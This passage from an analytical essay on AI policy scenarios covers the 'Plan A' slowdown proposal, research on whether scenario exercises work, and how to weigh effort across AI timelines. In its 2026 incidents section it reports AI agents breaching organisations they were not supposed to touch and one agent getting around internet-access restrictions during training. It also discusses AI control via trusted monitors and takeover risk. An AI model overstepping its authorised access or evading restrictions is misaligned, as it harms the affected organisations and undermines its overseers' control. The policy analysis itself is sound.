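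*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* admits that stories take longer to read than lists of principles and hide which parts their writers are sure of. It also treats one good story as a minimum standard that doesn't prove a policy is good overall, so a ministry would still need to try the policy in several different futures, such as those in CFG's set. A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often don't follow their country's interests, so a story in which everybody does may be less realistic. The method allows such behaviour if the writer explains it, but a writer who has to justify every whim will probably include too few.

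### Plan A

The team then spent about a year writing a story around its own recommendations. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the 90-page scenario and its supplements in detail. Some caution about those details is sensible, because Hamamoto works for a Japanese AI consultancy, wrote the article with help from AI, and has already corrected several errors in his first version.

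In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election. In 2029, the new president proposes an international agreement and China accepts. The first year's rules are crude so that they are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare their major purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training stops, although people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

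Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Developers go slowly enough to be confident that each step is safe. They publish almost all their research, so that rivals and outside experts can spot problems. AI spreads across many companies and countries. Progress also has to be reversible, so it comes mainly from adding computing power rather than improving algorithms. A government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it is out. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field and developers stop making it more capable. They spend the next five years on alignment, then resume cautiously.

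China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where neither can easily protect them, so that each side can destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapses.

Lifland compared Plan A with the alternatives. The table shows his median estimates and the range of odds five team members gave each plan of happening. "Takeoff" here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over the world.

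| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | America slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company gives up some of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
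| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. If the figures are right, a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by about half a percentage point. That could justify working on an unlikely plan, but the figures came from the people recommending it.

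### Can Plan A arrive in time?

Hobbhahn takes the date as fixed and asks what can be done before it, whereas Plan A would move the date. But the agreement to move it also needs lead time. In the story, it comes in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise automate coding. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast put the median date for that milestone at November 2027, so an agreement with the same head start would have been due in November 2026.

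The equipment isn't ready either. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander estimated that the technology for monitoring data centres was one to two years away, or July 2027 at the earliest. He did some of the writing for Plan A and recommends grants to organisations developing the technology, so he knows the subject but also has reasons to be optimistic. The crude first year would help, because declarations and visiting inspectors need less new technology. Even then, both countries would have to fit devices that show nobody is secretly training a model on machines that are still serving customers.

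The team has partly adjusted. Hamamoto reports that in August it suggested America might do better to start with domestic regulation and extend it into an international deal later. Its options included temporarily pausing improvements to the most capable models and reserving a fixed share of computing power for customers and for safety work that outsiders can inspect. In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably. The US could take these steps without waiting for China, so they are more likely to pass the lead-time test. Judging by Lifland's figures for Plan C+, they would also gain less time.

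### The bargain between Washington and Beijing

Alexander explains that the story assumes America acts wisely, while every other country has to behave believably. This exemption is odd because *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns against stories in which somebody ignores their incentives. Someone advising a president can reasonably assume that the president follows the advice. But Congress, the courts and the AI companies also have to cooperate, and the story should also test whether they would.

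Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a related criticism. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, so Washington has as much reason to refuse it as Beijing has to agree. Beijing would have similar reason to refuse a deal that kept America far ahead. Inspectors can tell each side whether the other is complying, but they can't make either side want to stay in the deal. Alexander himself argues that China would agree because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. If he is right, America's lead makes Washington's consent less plausible, unless American leaders fear superintelligence more than they value being ahead.

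Cheating raises the same issue. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of success and infers that starting one wouldn't be worth it. A reader answered that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. That holds only if China values a slower America more than what it would lose if inspectors caught it.

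Friedman also notes that the team's own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 32% over the six years of Lifland's takeoff. Alexander accepts that such agreements are fragile, so he doesn't want to need one for long. The New START nuclear treaty ran out in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He expects hidden chips to become a serious threat after a decade or so, and better technology to make small secret projects more dangerous after that.

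A deal that collapses could be worse than no deal. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Tom Davidson's worry that Plan A builds up computing power that companies could use to race without restraint as soon as the rules failed. Each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres is meant to prevent this. Friedman replies that vulnerable data centres give each side a reason to strike first, or to strike on a false alarm. A commenter in the thread announcing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed limiting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve more freely, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years on its own. That would leave less computing power to misuse, but better algorithms would help anyone who was hiding some.

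### Too cautious or not cautious enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work even if both governments kept to it. He expects that people using AI to solve alignment will settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He prefers Plan S, an indefinite halt, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch. The team thinks Plan S might be better, but expects a halt to collapse within about a decade, with less alignment research done by then than under Plan A. The choice depends on how hard alignment is and how long rival governments can keep an agreement.

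Other critics reject the danger itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. It is a timeline-contingent plan in RAND's sense, and it would be expensive if superintelligence is not in fact near. Its economic forecasts make it harder to persuade doubters. According to Hamamoto, the American economy in the scenario grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, a forecast that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute compared to science fantasy. The story needs growth close to that rate to fund the generous payments to citizens that make the slowdown popular, though the case for slowing down doesn't depend on it.

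Kokotajlo knows that governments may ignore him, but he told Axios in *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Some of the preparation doesn't require a grand bargain. In its September summary, the team asks the US government to start by bringing in more AI experts, tracking computing power, enforcing existing export controls, requiring more transparency and paying for research on verification. Friedman also supports verification research and a stronger ability to regulate AI at home, and would build up to a treaty through crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

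## Do scenario exercises improve judgment and preparation?

The invented institute ended its morning with plans to sign up experts and draft an emergency order, but an invented example can't show that exercises work. A real exercise might make people's forecasts more accurate, help them make better decisions, or prompt an organisation to fix problems it would otherwise have left alone. It can do any one of these without the others. For example, a minister might leave a game with an exaggerated fear of rogue AI and still fund something useful. Better forecasts may also lead to no action if the analyst who makes them has no budget to spend.

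Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Psychologists have run experiments on how scenarios affect forecasts, often with students, and a few researchers have studied what experts choose after working with scenarios. Some of the best records of whether governments act on what they learn from exercises are official inquiries into disasters they had rehearsed.

### Imagining a future makes it seem more likely

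*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its overall record didn't differ. Some students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, which made no further difference. Carroll interprets the results to mean that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it.

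Adding detail to a story can have a similar effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 professional forecasters at a conference and published the results in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody noticed the contradiction. Someone who reads a single detailed scenario about AI also has no simpler version to compare it with.

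Imagining several futures can make forecasts less accurate. Tetlock tested this on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a summary by Econlib (2006), he had them work through many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, because every future seemed more likely. The experts also raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. The effect was strongest among subject specialists who were also "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded forecasters who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory, were protected by their habit of dismissing odd possibilities.

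A facilitator can correct part of this error by asking for all the probabilities together and making them add up to 100%. If an expert's total is 158%, an outcome she put at 30% should fall to about 19%. This doesn't help if the exercise has made the wrong outcomes look relatively more likely, since rescaling doesn't change their order.

Training seems to help more. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider more possible futures, use decision trees and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. The probability training taught people,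 among other things, to ask how often similar events had happened.

Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were more accurate still. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters in the first year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
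|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The gain from scenario training was small and came mostly in the first week, when forecasters had little information. By the last week, working in a team helped more than either scenario training or probability training. The researchers kept probability training for the second year and dropped scenario training.

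The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, close to the horizon that short-timeline planners care about. However, the volunteers learned a forecasting technique and then answered dozens of questions with known deadlines. They did not spend an afternoon working through a single imagined future, which is closer to what Carroll and Tetlock tested and what most AI exercises involve.

### Acting out a conflict

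Role-play has a much better record at one narrow task, predicting what the parties to a dispute will decide. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. In one of the conflicts, nurses had gone on strike over pay. Students played the managers, the union's negotiators and a mediator, usually bargained for 45 minutes to an hour, and then chose the option on a list that matched their agreement. Other students read the same material and chose the outcome they thought most likely, as did 21 game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically. On average, 64% of the role-plays matched the real outcome, compared with 37% of the game theorists' forecasts, 28% of the students' unaided forecasts and the 27% expected from guessing.

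Some commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore took the five earlier conflicts in which the parties had interacted and added three of the kinds that game theorists seemed to prefer.

| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
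|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over public money | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A takeover bid for a regional telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers at a steel company, over an investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
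| An employee and her employer, over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did best in all eight disputes. When Green combined the role-plays of each dispute into one forecast, he got the right answer in seven. The benefit seems to come from the interaction between players, because reading the role descriptions didn't make people's predictions any more accurate in an earlier experiment.

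Not everyone accepted the comparison. A 2016 blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*, summarises a commentary by G. Wright and an objection by another critic, Bolton. Bolton argued that designing a role-play takes game theory, since somebody has to identify the parties and what they want. This is a fair point about where the credit belongs, but it doesn't make the forecasts less accurate. Wright doubted that game theory can say much about one-off disputes. If he is right, outperforming game theorists is weak evidence for role-play, although role-play also had twice the success rate of students using their own judgement.

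If the person who wrote the descriptions and the lists of options knew how each dispute had ended, a hint could have slipped in. But the other students and the game theorists read the same descriptions and chose from the same lists, so a hint could explain the role-players' advantage only if it helped them more than everyone else.

The results also come from a small group of researchers. Of the 158 role-play forecasts in Green's first study, 119 came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues. Armstrong then argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the study's biases favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that his critics' concerns didn't threaten his conclusion. Green's own role-plays did about as well as Armstrong's, which is reassuring, but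 a test by somebody with no attachment to the method would be stronger evidence.

Avin and colleagues cite this line of research in support of Intelligence Rising, but it supports a narrower kind of game. Green's players predicted one decision, from a short list, in a dispute that had already taken shape, whereas players of Intelligence Rising make several decisions in a row and can try almost anything. If a role-play has an independent 62% chance of getting each decision right, it has only about a 6% chance of getting six in a row right. A better use of Green's method would be to ask one question, such as whether China would accept a particular inspection clause, give players a short list of possible answers, and run the negotiation ten times with different people.

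### What people choose afterwards

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker asked business students to forecast figures such as a firm's profit margin and to give a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. He suggests that scenarios use one bias to counter another. A good story makes an unlikely event feel possible, which helps overconfident people. The same effect may have gone too far in Tetlock's experts.

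In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, by contrast, psychology undergraduates who had read scenarios became more confident in their long-range forecasts of such things as Chicago's murder rate. Unlike Schoemaker, Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, but their students knew less about what they were forecasting than Schoemaker's participants did. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

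*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, people's tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. It also raised the students' ratings of the quality of their own decisions more than traditional strategy tools did, but people may simply think better of a decision after using a more elaborate method.

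The best evidence on experts comes from American freight transport. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops for public agencies that were choosing roads, railway lines and port facilities for the next 30 years. The experts, who included company executives and government planners, first made recommendations and said how confident they were in them. They then spent the morning working through one assigned scenario and the afternoon comparing it with the others, answering the same questions again after each session.

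By the end of the day, the experts had changed 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and 69% in the second. Their average confidence hardly moved, going from 81.1% to 81.4% in the second workshop. The percentages of changed judgements overstate the scenarios' effect, because even a small shift in confidence counted as a change, and some people would have answered differently the second time without seeing any scenario. There was no control group to measure how many.

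After the morning session of the second workshop, 63% of the changed judgements about investments that suited the assigned scenario had become more favourable, and 69% of those about investments that the scenario made wasteful had become less favourable. The researchers had assigned scenarios at random, so the experts hadn't picked futures that fitted their views. But the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as suiting a scenario, so part of this result only shows that their judgements were consistent with their votes. Even so, a ministry that rehearses only a fast takeoff has reason to expect its staff to come out favouring fast-takeoff policies.

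The experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% overall. An official who is certain that AGI is decades away may therefore benefit less from an exercise than a colleague who is already unsure.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to each of 13 types of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible option, paying for specific projects, fell from 65% before the scenarios to 50% afterwards. The researchers' statistical tests treat the 351 choices as independent, although only 27 people made them, so the result is less certain than the tests suggest. The 15-point shift towards more flexible options is still substantial, but nobody can yet say whether it led to better ports. The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations.

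*Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer to measuring whether people act well, using a business simulation in which players had to change their strategy to succeed. Players who did a multiple-scenario analysis were more likely to switch because they came to believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had done before. Being able to change strategy would help the managers in the worked example, who had to reconsider their emergency work when the evaluators' report arrived.

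What people read before a session also matters. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates were given real but one-sided material about the business environment. This dramatically changed how they saw the future and what scenarios they wrote. The organisers of the AI Futures tabletop in Montreal suggested *AI 2027* as preparation. They could test the effect of this choice by giving half the players a slow-progress scenario instead.

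The evidence for the AI games is mostly testimony. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that forthcoming work would discuss evaluations of Intelligence Rising's participants. Their own study records how the three facilitators' views changed. They became more worried about war and more willing to accept China "winning" a race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. But ChatGPT came out while they were running the games and changed many people's minds about AI, so some of these changes might have happened without the games.

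The facilitators also admit that, although they had rehearsed rapid progress dozens of times, they were unprepared for their own gut reactions when it arrived in a real product with little warning. They could still reason their way to a new view and redirect their work. If the people who know the game best were unprepared, playing it for one afternoon probably won't make a minister calm in a crisis, though it may help her recognise what is happening.

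Natalia Zwarts and Ondrej Palicka of RAND Europe compare wargames to fire drills in an article for The Conversation. They call wargames extremely useful but give no measure of how players responded to later emergencies. Organisers of AI games could adapt a measure from fire drills, in which somebody times how long the building takes to empty. They could time how long a government takes to find someone who can assess a company's claim.

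### Acting on what an exercise finds

An organisation can also get a good forecast from an exercise and ignore it. Green gives the example of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state generator in 1999. Its executives played the rival companies' managers in simulated trading. The executives behaved so differently from how they thought the market should and would work that they disregarded the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is one man's recollection, but it shows how people can dismiss a correct forecast because it surprises them.

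Governments have also accepted an exercise's findings and then not fully acted on them. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic in the United Kingdom. Public Health England's report on the exercise concluded that the country's plans and capabilities weren't sufficient for such a pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need for more capacity in social care. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, the government counted only eight of the 22 lessons as complete by June 2020, more than three and a half years after the exercise. Part of the follow-up had stalled while officials prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal.

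After Cygnus, officials did finish drafting emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic. The government based the Coronavirus Act on that draft, and Parliament passed the act within days in March 2020. This is probably the clearest case of a rehearsal changing a later response. Like the invented institute's draft order, the draft legislation required little money and could be kept until it was needed.

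The scenario also limited what anyone could learn, because Cygnus opened in the seventh week of the pandemic. The virus had already spread widely, so players had little reason to ask how to stop it early. Participants in Alice, a smaller exercise that year about the coronavirus MERS, did raise quarantine and contact tracing. The inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An AI exercise that opens with agents already spread around the world, as the second turn of Robot Insurgency does, also leaves out the early period when players could consider how to stop the spread.

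The US Department of Health and Human Services led Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that ended in August 2019. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. The department's after-action report found confusion over which federal agency was in charge. It also found that the country couldn't make enough protective equipment and medicines for itself. The first American case of COVID-19 was confirmed in January 2020, about five months after the exercises ended.

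Five months isn't long enough to build a domestic mask industry, so the shortages of 2020 are weak evidence of whether officials took the exercise seriously. Deciding who is in charge doesn't require new manufacturing capacity, yet in March 2020, with the pandemic under way, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the health department's leadership of public health emergencies on its list of high-risk problems, partly because roles and responsibilities were unclear.

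Cygnus and Crimson Contagion are a biased sample of exercises. Inquiries study disasters, so they miss exercises that prevented one by leading someone to fix a fault. The two cases still show that a government can pay for a large exercise, agree with its findings, and still have the main gaps open years later.

As a remedy, the British inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan naming who will do what, unless national security prevents it. Someone who expects transformative AI in 26 weeks would need to move much faster, because a plan published at the six-month deadline would leave no time to carry it out before the AI arrived.

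### The incidents of 2026

AI exercises got something like a test in the summer of 2026, when AI companies' agents reached computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Hugging Face was attacked on 11–13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported.

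Players in RAND's crisis games had asked for several things that turned out to matter.

| What players wanted | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| To find out quickly who is behind an attack | OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and about a week after the attack |
| Independent technical assessment | METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August |
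| A way to stop the agents | OpenAI, which was running the agents, moved to contain them |
| A channel to China | On 25 September the United States announced a US–China channel for AI incidents |

The four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's finding are the most instructive part, because players in Robot Insurgency were reluctant to wait for certainty before acting against a suspect. The real attack killed nobody and put no president under pressure to retaliate, but after a more damaging one, a committee could have spent those four days planning against the wrong enemy while an American company had records showing the real source. This is a strong case for requiring AI companies to check their own systems as soon as an attack becomes public, which is more specific than the fast attribution players usually asked for.

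The new channel to China is what all four groups in Robot Insurgency had wanted, and RAND had published their request 11 months earlier. This is weak evidence that the game led to the channel, which came out of a summit between the two presidents after a summer of real incidents. Diplomats could easily have thought of a hotline without a tabletop exercise.

The companies then slowed down, which people playing AI companies in Intelligence Rising seldom did. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI later said it had delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were partial, and neither company stopped competing, but they suggest that games may exaggerate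 how unwilling companies are to stop, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure.

They also didn't solve the problem. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, and within days it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model that was planned for release in October and hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

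OpenAI seems to have reacted faster and more broadly in September than in July. If so, two months of real incidents, under scrutiny from investigators and Congress, are enough to explain the change. Even just after going through the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had an agent slip past its controls, so a rehearsal alone would probably not have fixed them.

None of this shows that an exercise changed how either company responded. OpenAI says its teams run preparedness exercises, so one may have affected its response, but the company hasn't said publicly which emergencies they practised before July or what they fixed afterwards. To test whether exercises help, a company would need a dated record from before an incident. It could stage a drill in which one of its agents contacts an outside system, time how long staff take to trace the agent and cut off its access, and record what slowed them. If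 staff fixed those problems and were quicker in the next real incident, the company would have better evidence that rehearsal helps than any AI exercise has yet produced.

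## How much effort should go to short timelines

A company that runs such a drill has to take engineers off other work, and a foundation that pays for one has less money left for projects that need a decade. How much they should give up depends on how likely short timelines are and on leverage, which is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome in a given world. Transformative AI arrives within about three years in a short world, in about ten years in a medium world, and in about twenty years in a long world.

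The usual argument for focusing on short timelines has three premises: short timelines are likely enough to matter, effort does more if they occur because few other people will have acted, and only people working now can influence what happens in them. If AI arrives in 2045 instead, others will have almost two decades to help. If all three premises hold, a planner should give short timelines more effort than their probability alone would justify.

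In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned much of this argument into a formula. He compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. When nobody knows whether a problem needs 100 or 100,000 researcher-years, he expects each doubling of total work to add roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each extra researcher-year adds about a hundred times as much to the chance of success in the smaller effort.

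The value of extra work on the soon problem relative to the later one is then the product of three ratios. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the value of each.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon ÷ chance that it comes later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work to the soon problem ÷ its relevance to the later one | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
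| Total work the later problem will get ÷ total work the soon one will get | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |

The median guesses multiply to 3.3, which makes extra work on short timelines about three times as valuable. But the lowest guesses multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one researcher's guesses to another's could reverse the conclusion.

### How likely is likely enough?

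If short timelines are very neglected, they can deserve priority without being very likely. With the other two medians unchanged, work on short timelines is more valuable than work on longer ones whenever AI is at least one-fifteenth as likely to come soon as later.

Many forecasters are well above that level. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, although his median is 2038. A post on the blog Multiplier adopts the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's shorter timelines, with roughly a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031.

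However, Cotton-Barratt's "soon" covered the years up to 2035, and people can do much more in 20 years than in three. His factor of three is therefore weak evidence about worlds with only three years left, even if those worlds are likely enough to take seriously.

Multiplier suggests asking when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, which may be a better date to use than when AI becomes able to automate research. Some of these decisions will come before that point, but others, such as how to use AI's abilities to improve civilisation, will come afterwards. Greenblatt puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. So even someone who thinks automated research could well arrive by late 2028 may expect most of the important decisions to come after that, which weakens the case for treating the arrival date as a deadline.

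### Who else will have acted?

More AI safety work will probably get done if timelines are long, because there will be more time and a growing number of people to do it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Taylor and MacAskill also expect governments and other philanthropists to spend more as they learn about the risk.

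A commenter on an earlier essay by Ord objected that people who start early only take the easiest work, which leaves harder work for those who follow, so the two effects cancel out. This is a good objection to the claim that early work is worth more within a single world, but it doesn't affect the comparison between worlds. If AI arrives before most later researchers have started, nobody else will do the work that an early researcher leaves undone.

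Whether short timelines are neglected today depends on which group you look at. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided them for fear of looking silly. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will most likely seem, in hindsight, to have wasted the time. By 2026 Ord thought that governments, academics and civil society were still doing too little about the early arrival of advanced AI, but that people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against it and might even be betting on it. He wasn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. If he is right, neglect is a much stronger reason for a ministry to work on short timelines than for an AI safety institute to do so.

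AI could do enough research to make an extra researcher-year worth almost as much in a long-timeline world as in a short one. Suppose people put 1,000 researcher-years into a problem in the short world and 10,000 in the long one. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the short world. If AI then adds the equivalent of 50,000 researcher-years in each, the totals become 51,000 and 60,000, and an extra researcher-year is worth only about 18% more in the short world. It would also add very little in either world. People would do better to work on what determines whether they can trust and use the AI's research, such as Hobbhahn's aim that the first AI to speed up alignment research should not be scheming.

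But AI may not add the same amount in each world. Forethought expects takeoff to be faster when timelines are short, which would leave less time to use AI labour before superintelligence arrives. If AI adds only 5,000 researcher-years in the short world and 50,000 in the long one, the totals are 6,000 and 60,000, so the long world again has ten times as much. The AI labour also helps only if the companies use it for safety. Rob Wiblin said in introducing a podcast interview with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that AI companies say they will redirect resources to alignment and security at the critical time, but that none has committed to a particular share of its AI labour.

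### What can wait?

A foundation that earns 5% a year after inflation has 48% more to spend after eight years. A grant meant for long timelines therefore has to do more good now than 1.48 times as much money would do in eight years. A grant meant for short timelines doesn't have to meet this standard, because the money will be no use for that purpose later. This is a good reason for a foundation to lean towards short timelines in this year's budget, even if it expects to spend most of its endowment on long ones.

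Two reasons to prioritize work on short timelines, that it is neglected and that it is "now or never", partly overlap. Scenarios with long timelines get more work largely because people can still act later. The foundation should be careful not to count the overlap twice.

Some work for long timelines also can't be postponed. Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project sorts work by when people should do it. Research on a specific risk often benefits from delay, since early researchers may pick the wrong risk or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Training, choosing a direction and recruiting are better done early because their benefits accumulate, and an early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through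 many stages in order, so adding people near the end can't make up for a late start.

When Ord wrote this, the median estimate in a survey of experts was 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He recommended concentrating on groundwork for the next decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later decades. That decade is now over, so by his schedule research on specific risks should get a larger share of the effort today, even for someone who still expects human-level AI in the 2040s.

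Cotton-Barratt's second formula assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today remains a 1% boost permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on the resources people will add later. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the sooner one. Multiplying that by the 0.22 for relative likelihood gives 0.66, so by this formula work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

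Ord meant the two formulas to err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie between them. The second formula depends on growth continuing until AI arrives, but he expected recruitment to level off once a movement had reached the people most likely to join. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. Saving all effort for long timelines is therefore risky too.

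### Worlds too short to change

Extra effort may do little to reduce the chance of disaster, even when that chance is high. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of capable people to be the main limit, because new projects couldn't spend tens of billions of dollars well in time. A fast takeoff would also make some of the most promising safeguards less effective. These safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and restrain stronger ones, which may no longer be possible if the stronger systems pull far ahead within weeks.

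Cotton-Barratt's curve also exaggerates the value of work when there is very little time. It makes the first hour on any problem almost infinitely valuable, although many projects are useless until they are finished. Suppose a monitoring system takes 500 researcher-years to build, and a world with short timelines has time for only 100. Another researcher-year spent on the system in that world achieves nothing, but on the curve it would still be worth ten times as much as one in a world with time for 1,000.

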